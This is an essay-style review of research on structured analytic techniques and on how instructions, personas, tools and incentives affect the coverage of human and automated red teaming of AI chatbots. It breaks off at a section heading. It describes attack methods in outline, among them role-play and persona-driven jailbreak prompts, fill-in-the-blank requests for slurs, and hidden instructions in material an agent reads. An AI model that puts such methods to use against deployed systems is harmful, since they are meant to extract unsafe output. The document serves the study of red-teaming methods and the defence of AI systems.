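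In **Team A/Team B**, two groups each build the best case for a different hypothesis. The name comes from a 1976 exercise in which hand-picked panels challenged the intelligence agencies' analysts on Soviet military power. According to Marchio, the panels on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively. A third panel, on the much broader question of Soviet aims, wrote a long polemic against the analysts, which soon leaked. A red team using this method should probably choose a narrow question, such as whether the refund limit can be broken. That could make its search of the refund system more thorough, but it wouldn't lead the team to a new part of the chatbot.

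**Red Hat analysis** asks analysts to put themselves in an adversary's position and work out what the adversary would do. It is meant to counter mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as our own would. Imagining a role hardly improved people's predictions in the conflict experiments, so a red team should treat its Red Hat results as ideas to test and label them as imagined. Artner and colleagues describe an intelligence paper that presented scenarios from a foreign government's viewpoint without making clear whether they came from reporting or the analysts' imagination.

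In **"What if?" analysis**, analysts assume that an event has happened and explain how it could have come about, without estimating how likely it is. In one exercise involving several US agencies, analysts considered what might trigger a harmful event, when it might occur, who might carry it out and how. This resembles a premortem, but the organiser names the event instead of letting people imagine any failure. If the shop's manager asks testers to assume that a stranger has obtained a customer's address, they may think of five ways it could have happened. The team could count these as five failure types if it sorts failures by cause, but only as one if it sorts them by harm.

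### A trial with 50 analysts

Much of the experimental research concerns another technique, analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, and supporting evidence doesn't add to an explanation's score.

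Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested this on 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged about 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half to learn and use the technique, while the other half worked however they liked. All the analysts read about a fictional prisoner who belonged to one of four tribes. They were told each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. They then estimated the probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe, and the researchers compared these estimates with probabilities calculated from the same information.

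| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (random guessing gives 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each clue and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the technique helped. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their final estimates were no more accurate. The researchers did reduce the error by 61% with simple arithmetic, adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts.

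The two groups may have worked more similarly than the researchers intended. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written work and found that 80% of those not trained in the technique drew a similar table. Most of the trained analysts ignored the technique's rule to count only the evidence against an explanation. The trial is therefore a fair test of what the training added, but a weaker test of whether organising evidence in a table helps.

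Later trials were no more encouraging. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that the technique did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. In 2020, Enide Maegherman and colleagues had 191 law students investigate a fictional suspect. The students asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could confirm guilt, whether they had learned the technique or only read about cognitive bias.

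Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core techniques was more favourable, calling this one effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion, arguing that the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and almost never measured accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which the technique reduced confirmation bias among people who weren't analysts but had no effect on analysts.

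A more basic limitation for red teaming is that the trial with 50 analysts can't show whether the technique helps people think of possibilities they would have missed. The technique's first step is to identify all the possible explanations, but everyone in the trial already knew there were four tribes, so they had no other explanations to find.

### Corrections that go too far

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two broader criticisms of these techniques in 2018. The first is that the techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. Training analysts to avoid overconfidence will help if they are overconfident, but will make their judgments worse if they are already underconfident. Mandel and Alan Barnes had found in 2014 that Canadian analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident.

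Blind-spot prompts similarly assume that testers search too narrowly, but some may search too broadly. A tester who makes one attempt at each of 40 possible failures might miss many that would have appeared on the fifth attempt. Telling this tester to look somewhere new could reduce the number of failures they confirm. A manager should therefore check how testers have divided their attempts before deciding whether to ask them to look for new failures or make more attempts at the ones they have already tried.

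The other criticism is that the techniques can add noise, meaning random differences between judgements of the same evidence. In the tribe exercise, a full table would have needed 48 ratings, one for each combination of 12 clues and four tribes. Two analysts may rate the same clue differently, and so may one analyst on different days. These differences can build up over the steps of a technique, even though the finished table looks objective.

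Noise is a clear problem when several people estimate the same probability, but it may matter less in a search. If two testers interpret a vague instruction differently, they may look in different places and find more between them. Such differences would do harm later, when the team has to agree on which failures are serious and which belong to the same type.

### Assigned and sincere disagreement

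Managers had told Colby's staff that a devil's advocate would be artificial, and psychologists later tested whether this matters. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone was assigned to disagree.

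Both findings can be true, since an assigned critic may be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one, perhaps because people can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the person raising it is playing a part. A sincere critic is also likely to keep arguing after the first reply, and may have noticed something that led to the disagreement.

Artner and colleagues, citing Nemeth and her colleagues among others, report that devil's advocacy doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already favoured. People may feel they have considered the other side once they have answered a few objections.

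This is a particular risk for a red teamer who has to argue against their own conclusions. They choose the objection, know that they don't believe it, and decide when they have answered it. Suppose one of the shop's testers has concluded that customers can't see each other's orders. If told to argue the opposite, the tester might write that somebody could guess an order number, reply that the numbers are long, and become more certain. The research on devil's advocates mostly concerns challenges from other people, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

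The tester could avoid much of the problem by trying the objection on the chatbot. If they enter a few neighbouring order numbers and a stranger's order appears, it no longer matters whether the objection was sincere. Instructions that tell testers to disagree with themselves should therefore also tell them to try out their objections.

A manager can also look for existing disagreement. Before the team discusses its results, each tester could privately write down which part of the chatbot they trust least. If one tester distrusts the refund system and everyone else considers it safe, that person is a good choice to test it.

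### Transparency and teamwork

Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A structured assessment also leaves a record that others can review and revise as events develop.

Artner and colleagues add that the techniques help analysts with different backgrounds work together. They criticise existing experiments for mostly testing people individually. The trial with 50 analysts also tested people individually. Some benefits might appear only when colleagues compare their tables and discover where they disagree.

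This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the techniques protect analysts from errors in thinking, which is the claim that made them popular. A simpler record might also work as well. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts consider the techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Supporters reply that using them early can save time on editing later.

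A record of testers' assumptions could be more valuable to a red team than to an individual tester. If each tester writes down what they assumed was safe, their manager can compare the lists and see which assumptions everyone shared. Those are good places to look for a blind spot, and a second team could start there. The benefit would come from comparing the lists, so it could occur even if writing them didn't give any tester a new idea.

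### More possibilities or better judgements?

Most of this research measures whether people reached an accurate judgement or weighed evidence fairly, but red teamers trying to improve coverage need to know whether people considered more possibilities. Artner and colleagues list nearly the same question as open: do the techniques lead analysts to examine outcomes they would otherwise have ignored?

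One of the few pieces of evidence on these techniques comes from a pilot study of 63 intelligence papers, about 18 of which showed signs of using at least one. Papers that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. The others tended to predict a single outcome and to assume that current trends would continue.

The pilot doesn't show that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts or their managers chose when to use them, and may have done so when the future looked especially uncertain. The reviewers knew which papers used a technique, and they relied on their own judgement instead of counting outcomes. The most common technique was writing alternative scenarios, and a paper built around four scenarios will contain more than one outcome even if the analysts had all four in mind before they began.

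Two other findings bear more directly on the number of ideas. Nemeth and her colleagues measured both the quantity and quality of solutions, and found that sincere disagreement produced better results than an assigned role. Coulthart's review found evidence that group brainstorming, which the CIA also recommends, reduces both the number and quality of ideas. Neither finding shows how many different kinds of possibility a team considered, but both suggest that a procedure for generating alternatives can work less well than independent thinking.

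A technique that widens the range of possibilities analysts consider could also make their judgements less accurate. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions worse. A forecaster who imagines ten vivid ways for a government to fall may start to think that its fall is likely. Artner and colleagues also note the counterargument that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen.

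Wrong guesses matter less in red teaming because people can test many of their ideas. This doesn't hold if the tests are slow or expensive, or if the team reports its suspicions without checking them.

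## What happens when human AI red teamers get different instructions or different colleagues?

Most of the evidence about prompts comes from people judging plans, looking for hazards or analysing intelligence. A few studies have observed people testing AI models with different instructions, tools or teammates, but very few assigned participants to conditions at random. Feffer and colleagues varied the wording of red-teaming instructions in a large experiment, but all their attackers were AI models, and they call for similar studies with people. The closest study with people is a controlled experiment with 20 graduate students, but it tested a software tool instead of a prompt.

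### Instructions assembled at random

The largest of the human studies is STAR, which Weidinger and colleagues designed at Google DeepMind to stop testers from drifting back to familiar weaknesses. In January 2024, 225 people used it to attack a proprietary AI model in 8,360 conversations. Before each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five settings:

- a rule from the model's safety policy that the tester should try to make it break
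- how aggressive to be (low, medium or high)
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information or looking for entertainment
- a topic, which testers chose for themselves but had to settle on before they started
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target by race, gender or both.

The program chose most of the settings at random. A tester might have to push as hard as possible for help with a dangerous activity while pretending to want an explanation, then get a different combination for the next conversation. In the furniture shop, the first instructions might be "get a refund without proof, politely, as someone returning a gift", and the second "get another customer's address, aggressively, as someone tracking a delivery".

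STAR is closer to a category list than to a blind-spot prompt, because somebody has to write its lists of rules, uses and groups. It can send testers to a neglected part of those lists, but apart from the topic they choose, it gives them little reason to look beyond them.

As the researchers wanted, testers spread their attacks fairly evenly across the races and genders on the list. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough people from those groups. The even spread also helped reveal a pattern that a looser exercise could easily have missed. The model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men.

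Detailed instructions also have drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five settings because testers can only keep so many in mind, and they warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise if they are given a script for every conversation. They suggest letting specialists treat the settings as starting points.

### Did STAR widen the search?

Weidinger and colleagues say in their abstract that STAR improves coverage. To test this, they compared its conversations with those from the Anthropic exercise with crowdworkers and from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, both earlier exercises that gave testers more freedom. They also included real conversations that users of a chatbot had flagged for its bad behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, had a computer sort them into 20 groups by similarity, and gave each group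 a label such as "racism" or "maths".

The published counts for each group make it possible to calculate how widely each set of conversations was spread:

| Conversations | Share in the three largest groups | Groups with at least 1% of conversations | Share in two groups: advice, and software or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52% | 14 of 20 | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | 43% | 16 of 20 | 0.7% |
| STAR | 56% | 13 of 20 | 1.3% |
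| Flagged by users | 55% | 17 of 20 | 44% |

STAR's conversations were, if anything, the most concentrated, partly because the researchers chose to focus on hate speech and stereotypes. Two of STAR's three largest groups were about gender and race. In their discussion, which is more modest than their abstract, the researchers conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones, and that STAR's advantage is control over where testers look.

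Even that conclusion is shaky, because the three exercises involved different people, models and aims. The researchers acknowledge that they used existing data instead of experimentally varying the instructions. The groups also reflect what people talked about, including in attacks that failed, so they are closer to a measure of prompt diversity than of coverage. In a fair test, some of the 225 testers would have been told only to make the model misbehave.

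The last column of the table may be more useful to a red team than the comparison between exercises. Two groups, one covering advice and recommendations and the other software and image analysis, contained 44% of the conversations that users had flagged but only about 1% of the red teamers' conversations. Red teamers in all three exercises mostly ignored these areas, even though their instructions were very different.

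This gap looks a lot like a shared blind spot, though some of it has other explanations. STAR's testers couldn't upload files, for example, and users may flag an answer because it is useless rather than harmful. A safety policy wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to the blind spot, but a manager could look for similar gaps by sorting customer complaints and the team's own attempts into the same categories.

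### Personas that testers write themselves

Deng and colleagues let testers choose whose point of view to use, whereas STAR told them what to attack. In their PersonaTeaming Playground, a tester writes a persona and an AI model rewrites attack prompts to suit it. The tester can then edit the prompts, change the persona or ask for suggestions. Eleven people who evaluate generative AI for a living warmed up by rewriting prompts by hand for about ten minutes, then using a tool that offered ready-made risk categories and attack styles for about ten more. They then had about thirty minutes to use the Playground with their own personas.

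Ten of the eleven wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually mentioning hobbies such as hiking or cooking, and often their job or where they grew up. When they wrote about someone else, they tended to choose people with useful skills, such as a spy who had lived in Germany and Russia.

Participants who wrote their persona as themselves were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful, while those who wrote about someone else went further. One participant said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." If a tester thinks of an attack but finds it too unpleasant to type, the attack goes untested, and a fictional character might help prevent that. The shop's manager could therefore ask testers to write about "a swindler called Jake" instead of asking them to imagine that they are swindlers themselves. Deng and colleagues warn that writing about a character may also make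 the prompts less like what a real user would write.

All eleven participants were surprised by prompts that the AI model had written from their own personas. One had described a product designer, and the model wrote a request from a frustrated designer who wanted help writing a speech against the needs of disabled people. The attack worked. Several participants also said the separate suggestions helped when they kept trying the same things. One read a suggestion about a persona's technical skills and thought of something different, a researcher with an urgent deadline and no technical support.

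People's surprise is some evidence that the tool led them to prompts they wouldn't have thought of alone. But a surprising prompt can produce a familiar failure, and the study didn't count how many types of failure people found in each session.

Even if it had, the design couldn't show that personas were responsible for any difference. A tester who found one new type of failure every five minutes, whatever the method, would find two by hand, two with the categories and six with personas, so personas would seem to have tripled the result. The order of the sessions was also fixed. By the third, participants had practised for twenty minutes and had seen a menu of attack styles they could borrow, but they may also have been tired. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and call for a larger experiment that varies it or gives each method to different people. That experiment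 would also need to give every method the same amount of time.

The study did find that participants who made more edits to the AI-written prompts had more successful attacks (a strong correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made three edits and never succeeded.

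Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is more productive than writing more personas. That may be true of yield, although eleven people are too few to be sure. Writing personas also leaves less time for edits, so some trade-off between the two is likely. The result doesn't show how either one affects coverage.

### Tools that show testers where they haven't looked

A tool can also help testers see gaps by giving them a map of possible topics. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) describes one called Weaver. The tester enters a starting topic, such as "online toxicity", and an AI model answers a set of standard questions about it, including what types exist and what motivates it. Weaver then picks about ten answers that are relevant but not too similar and displays them as branches of a tree. Testers can expand any branch, ask for more or add their own.

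Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could judge the position a text took on feminism or climate change. Each student did two 30-minute sessions, one on each subject, and used Weaver in only one of them. The researchers varied which condition came first, so practice shouldn't have favoured either. The version without Weaver had almost the same interface and also suggested test cases, but students had to come up with the topics themselves. In each session, they tested the model for 25 minutes and then spent five minutes choosing topics worth testing in future.

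Students identified 57.6% more topics with Weaver than without it. To check whether the extra topics were just variations of each other, the researchers grouped similar topics from all 20 students, such as "rising sea level" and "sea surface temperature increase". Students with Weaver covered 47.7% more of these groups. Without it, they increasingly returned to groups they had already covered, and the difference between the two conditions grew over time.

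This is the best evidence from people testing AI models that changing what testers see can widen their search. But students found about 11 failures both with and without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect that in a longer session, people without the tool would run out of topics and fall behind. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The two sets of failures might also have differed in variety, which the totals don't measure.

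Weaver also made it easier to name a topic, because students with the tool could select one from the screen while those without it had to think of one. The MBA students had found it much harder to think of objectives than to recognise them on a list. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept good suggestions for where to look, but not that a prompt helps them think of places themselves.

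The suggestions were broad. Weaver's trees contained 87% of the feminism topics and 91% of the climate change topics that all 20 students together had come up with without Weaver. A manager who wants more topics might get many of them by asking an AI model for a list.

Weaver also created a bias. Students who used it explored violence much more than the others, but rarely considered science and engineering careers, which students without it often tested in connection with feminism. The researchers think the tool's suggestions may have anchored them. Showing testers the tree only after they have written their own topics may help, as with the MBA students' sample objectives.

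Two practitioners also tried Weaver on products they were building. One had been working for some time on a system that turned transcripts into instructions. While exploring the topics Weaver suggested, they noticed that the instructions always followed the order of the conversation, even when the speaker had taken a detour and the steps needed rearranging. The researchers sat with each practitioner for about three hours and offered help, which may have contributed to the results.

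Another tool, AdaTest++, shows testers a tree of the topics they have created, with the number of passed and failed tests beside each one (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*). A tester might see, for example, that religion has thirty tests and age has two. The tool also includes editable prompts for an AI model that helps write the tests. One asks the model for different types of test in a subject area, to help testers think of topics they would otherwise miss.

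Six industry practitioners each used the tool for thirty minutes. Three tested a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and found an average of 27.6 failures. The other three tested a question-answering bot and averaged 19.6. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether seeing the tree made anyone search more widely. The rate of 0.83 failures per minute was within the range for users of an earlier version, who had worked on simpler tasks.

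### What a prompt has to beat

A red team could also spend its money on more hours, more people, people from different backgrounds or better incentives. Suppose each of the shop's five testers takes 15 minutes to answer a blind-spot prompt. The prompt is worthwhile only if it helps them find more new types of failure than the shop could find by using those 75 minutes of testing time another way. No study of human AI red teamers has directly compared blind-spot prompts with these alternatives, but several give some idea of what the alternatives might achieve.

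The comparison should also include the time spent checking findings. STAR's participants spent 1,614 hours attacking the model and 1,622 hours judging the results. If the shop's ratio is similar, an option that produces fifty repeats of a known failure will use up reviewers' time as well as testers'.

### More hours or more people

Computer security has the most data on how finds accumulate. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies. They found that each participant could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme.

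Maillart and colleagues describe this with a model in which the chance of finding each further bug is a fixed fraction of the chance of finding the one before. If the fraction is 80%, a researcher who finds a first bug has an 80% chance of finding a second, a 64% chance of reaching a third, and so on. Such a researcher finds five bugs on average, however many the software contains. Researchers therefore do better by moving to another programme, and companies do better by attracting new researchers. They favour the explanation that each person brings particular skills and habits of mind, which reveal some bugs and not others.

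Discoveries also slowed with time. Most programmes had a burst in their first weeks, then a decline in which the weekly number of discoveries was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of weeks to the power of 0.4. By that formula, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first. The formula doesn't show how much an individual tester's output would fall, because many researchers left for newer programmes that offered easier finds. There were exceptions, such as Twitter, where researchers kept finding bugs at an almost constant rate.

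HackerOne programmes with more researchers turned up more bugs, and the number of bugs rose faster than the number of researchers. Maillart and colleagues treat this as a sign that large crowds are valuable. But if people search the same software independently, twice as many people should find less than twice as many distinct bugs, because some of them will find the same ones. In the NASA experiment on requirements documents, three people reading in their usual way found about twice as many errors as one person. The steeper rise on HackerOne could mean that researchers learned from each other, or that programmes with more bugs or better pay attracted more people.

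Anthropic's crowdworkers, STAR's testers and the students without Weaver worked in sessions much shorter than a bug bounty, and short sessions may end before people run out of ideas. In a study of 20 people who tested chatbots for 45 minutes, 14 said they needed longer. An extra hour is probably more useful to a tester who has just learned the system than to one who has spent a week on it. Weaver's results suggest that once a tester's new attempts keep falling into groups they have already covered, a new prompt or colleague is likely to be a better use of money than more time.

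The AdaTest++ study hints at what a new colleague might add. The six practitioners created 27 topics, and only two overlapped. Each person had noticed different things. One saw a children's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot simple maths questions. Another remembered questions they often typed into search engines and asked for the best restaurant in Seattle.

That is very little repetition, but Rastogi and colleagues gave half of the practitioners one system and half the other, so each person could overlap fully with only two colleagues. Those testing the text-labelling program also started with 13 topics from the researchers and created subtopics within them. Two people may also have given the same weakness different names. Still, a second person's half hour seems to have added several topics the first person hadn't considered.

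Adding a tester also takes training time that adding a prompt doesn't. The AdaTest++ practitioners needed about twenty minutes to learn the tool and the task before starting. If the shop had only 75 minutes, training would take more than a quarter of it, but in a project lasting weeks it would hardly matter.

### People who know the harm first-hand

Adding people may not help much if they all resemble the existing team. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily increase coverage unless the makeup of the team changes. It notes that crowdworkers tend to test the easiest weaknesses, and that the experts in red-teaming exercises mostly come from universities and AI companies. The argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

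STAR compared attacks on demographic groups by members of those groups with attacks by other people. About half came from each. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and any rule in 41%, compared with 29% and 35% for others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison measured how often attacks succeeded, so members could still have found different failures from those others found.

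Background mattered more when people judged the results. Weidinger and colleagues report in their tables that annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with about 39% for other annotators. (The main text instead gives 30% for other annotators.) The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% and about 41%, but not for stereotypes. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

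Testers can only report failures they recognise. If a tester gets the shop's chatbot to make a condescending remark about older customers but sees nothing wrong with it, they won't report it. The shop might therefore find more failures by asking a few older customers to read existing conversations than by asking its testers to imagine being 71, much as the couples did better by asking than by imagining.

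A more recent study shows what people can contribute from experience. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside the Seoul area. Each tried to make a commercial chatbot produce stereotypes about such graduates, usually for 45 minutes. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful, an average of 2.6 successes per person.

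Some of their attacks would have been hard for an outsider to invent. One participant had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. This person asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then phones a friend to discuss it.

Experience didn't prevent repetition, however. Participants often kept a successful format and replaced the characters. One used role-play in five of eight attacks, casting the chatbot as a job interviewer, then a member of an online community, then a blind date. These attacks may have revealed different harms, because they involved prejudice in different areas of life, but the same weakness may have caused them all. The researchers had given everyone a sheet of six attack strategies, which most people kept open throughout, and this probably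 encouraged the repetition.

Participants wanted examples closer to their own subject, including prompts that had worked for other people. Such examples might well have led to more successful attacks, but might also have made everyone's attacks more alike.

No outsiders did the same task, so the study can't show how many of the successes depended on personal experience. Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and afterwards they thought that other people valued their group less. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. Kim and colleagues had excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma and had people trained in counselling watch the sessions, precautions that many companies might not take. Using a persona avoids exposing anyone to insults about their own life, but a persona lacks the tutor's memories.

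### Paying for something new

Testers respond to what they are paid for, which can work against their instructions. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used a fill-in-the-blanks request for an insulting term, starting with a certain letter, for some group. By changing the group and the letter, they could produce many attacks with almost no thought. The researchers point out that people paid by the task have good reason to do this, since they earn more by finishing more tasks per hour. To act on a warning that the list is incomplete, these workers would have had to slow down and earn less.

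Weidinger and colleagues paid STAR's testers for their time instead, so that they had no reason to rush. Hourly pay removes the reward for repetition, but it doesn't reward testers for looking for something new. Bug bounties come closer, because they pay for each valid bug. Researchers also earned more on average for bugs they found later in a programme, which partly made up for those bugs being harder to find.

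*Beat the Machine*, a 2015 paper by Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost, challenged people to find a model's "unknown unknowns". Weidinger and colleagues cite it as an example of rewarding people for discovering important weaknesses. They wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet applied this approach to human red teaming of generative AI.

The shop could try paying testers by the hour, with a bonus for the first confirmed example of each new type of failure. The first leaked address would earn a bonus, for example, but a second refund obtained with a sad story would not. The manager would have to decide in advance what counts as a new type, or testers would have a reason to argue that sad stories about a dog and a cat are different types. The bonus could also discourage testers from sharing half-formed ideas with colleagues who might claim the bonus first.

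A bonus and a prompt might work best together. A warning can lead testers to search again, as it did with the MBA students, and a bonus would give them a more concrete reason to. To separate the two effects, the shop could randomly assign its testers to four groups that receive the prompt, the bonus, both or neither. It could then give every group the same number of hours and count the types of failure each one finds.

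## Do personas and reworded instructions widen what AI red teamers find?

An AI red teamer makes as many attempts as its budget allows, with or without a bonus or a warning that its list is incomplete. That warning seems to have helped the MBA students mainly by persuading them to search again, so it would help an AI red teamer much less. To widen what an AI model finds, a prompt has to change where the model looks.

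Researchers have tried giving AI attackers personas, rewording their instructions, sending them to untested parts of a system and asking them for varied answers. These experiments are easier to control than those with people, because researchers can run the same attacker thousands of times and change one thing. But most of them measure how often attacks succeed or how much the prompts differ, not how many types of failure the attacks reveal.

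### How an automated search works

Automated red teaming usually involves three roles, each played by an AI model. An attacker writes a test input, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then changes the input and tries again, often starting from the input that scored best. If a sad story almost gets a refund from the furniture shop's chatbot, the attacker's next attempt will probably be a sadder story. The attacker can therefore settle on one kind of successful attack, much as a human tester does.

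One remedy is an archive with a separate place for each kind of attack. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, use a grid that combines risk categories, such as self-harm, with attack styles, such as role play. Their search repeats five steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a cell of the grid to aim for.
2. An AI model writes several new versions of the prompt to fit that cell.
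3. The program discards versions whose wording is too similar.
4. The target answers the remaining prompts, and a judge estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe.
5. Prompts that score above a threshold go into the cell.

A prompt has to pass the threshold, but it doesn't have to beat the strongest attacks in other cells. This steers the search toward filling the whole grid.

An earlier method, Rainbow Teaming, kept only one prompt for each combination of risk category and attack style. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that passes, and against one model it collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Both methods used the same set of combinations, so most of the extra prompts share a risk category and attack style with many others.

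A grid also does not direct the search toward failures that fit none of its cells. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) gives some idea of how much a fixed list can miss. Its method found more than 8,000 weaknesses in a model outside the categories of garak, a tool that tests models with a fixed set of probes. A red team would not count these as 8,000 types of failure. They include weaknesses with casual ways of listing alternatives and with etiquette in different cultures, and many would never hurt anyone, but a team that relied on garak's categories would not have known about them.

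### One persona or many

Deng and colleagues tested whether personas improve on this kind of search by adding them to RainbowPlus. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The targets were six models from 2024 and 2025, two versions each of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.5. Every search began with the same set of up to 150 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

Four of the searches each used one fixed persona. In two others, GPT-4o wrote new personas during the search. It scored how well the new persona and the current one suited the prompt, then kept the better one. If they tied, it kept the new persona, which helped stop the search from settling on a single persona.

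| Persona | Average success rate | Average diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist (expert) | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother (ordinary user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (ordinary user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

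The historical revisionist persona had the most success, but its prompts were slightly less varied than those written without a persona. Deng and colleagues explain that prompts written for one character share elements tied to that character. The historical revisionist, for example, keeps setting requests in the past. Using a series of characters brings in different jobs, places and vocabularies. But a single persona doesn't always narrow the wording, since the yoga instructor's prompts were more varied than those written without a persona.

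The historical revisionist persona may have succeeded by getting the attacker to repeat a trick that already worked, which would raise the success rate without adding a new type of failure. When Deng and colleagues looked for words that set successful prompts apart from unsuccessful ones, the words for RainbowPlus alone were already mostly about history.

The diversity score doesn't show whether the prompts find different failures, because it measures only how many words they share. It ranges from near 0, when the prompts share nearly all their words, to near 1, when they share few. The fifty sad stories that all won undeserved refunds could therefore score well. "Show me Anna's order" and "Refund Anna's order" would score badly, although one might reveal a leaked address and the other a broken refund rule.

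Deng and colleagues suggest that the expert personas' explicit motives make attacks more successful, while the ordinary users' everyday circumstances make prompts more varied. This conclusion is tentative because they wrote only two fixed personas of each kind. The fixed ordinary users also did better against smaller models than against more robust ones, a difference that does not show in the averages.

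The age of the models is another reason for caution. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested two published methods for attacking AI agents that had high success rates against older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, neither method succeeded on more than 0.7% of attempts. These methods differ from the persona attacks because they hide instructions in material that an agent reads, but the results show how quickly a success rate can go out of date.

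### More personas or more searches?

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, IBM researchers Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) combined personas with "strategy cards", which give the attacker explanations and examples of particular ways of attacking. An AI model invents several characters with life stories, and another model rewrites the harmful goal to suit each one. A separate search then runs for each character, in parallel with the others.

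The researchers compared this with the method it builds on, using 50 harmful goals and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, as the target. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the share of goals achieved rose from 57.7% to 97.3%, and the number of successful prompts per goal rose from 0.72 to 2.98.

Adding only the strategy cards, without personas, raised the success rate by 34.7 percentage points, which was most of the improvement. The cards are a category list, so this is further evidence that supplying content helps. A companion paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the cards mainly raise the success rate while personas mainly raise the number of successful prompts.

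But the version with personas ran six searches, and the original method ran only one. Six searches would usually find more successful prompts even if the attacker played the same character in all of them. In the companion paper, the researchers try to account for this by projecting what the original method would achieve with more searches, based on its best result. As they added personas, Llama did better than the projection, and Mixtral, another attacker, roughly matched it. Two smaller IBM Granite models fell below it, probably because they produced redundant attempts.

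The number of queries per successful prompt also depended on the attacker model. It fell from about 78 to 30 with Llama but rose from about 35 to 85 with Granite 3.3 8B. A manager with a small attacker model might therefore do better with a few personas than with many.

Personas and cards together produced a more even mix of attack strategies. The original method relied heavily on role play, possibly because it showed the attacker the same two examples every time. With the new method, role play usually accounted for 30% to 50% of successful prompts, and several other strategies became common. The mix of strategies is more informative than a count of shared words, but the cards specified which strategies to use, so a more even mix is hardly surprising. The 50 goals were also fixed in advance, so the attacker could find new ways to achieve them but had no reason to look for other harms.

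### Changing only the instructions

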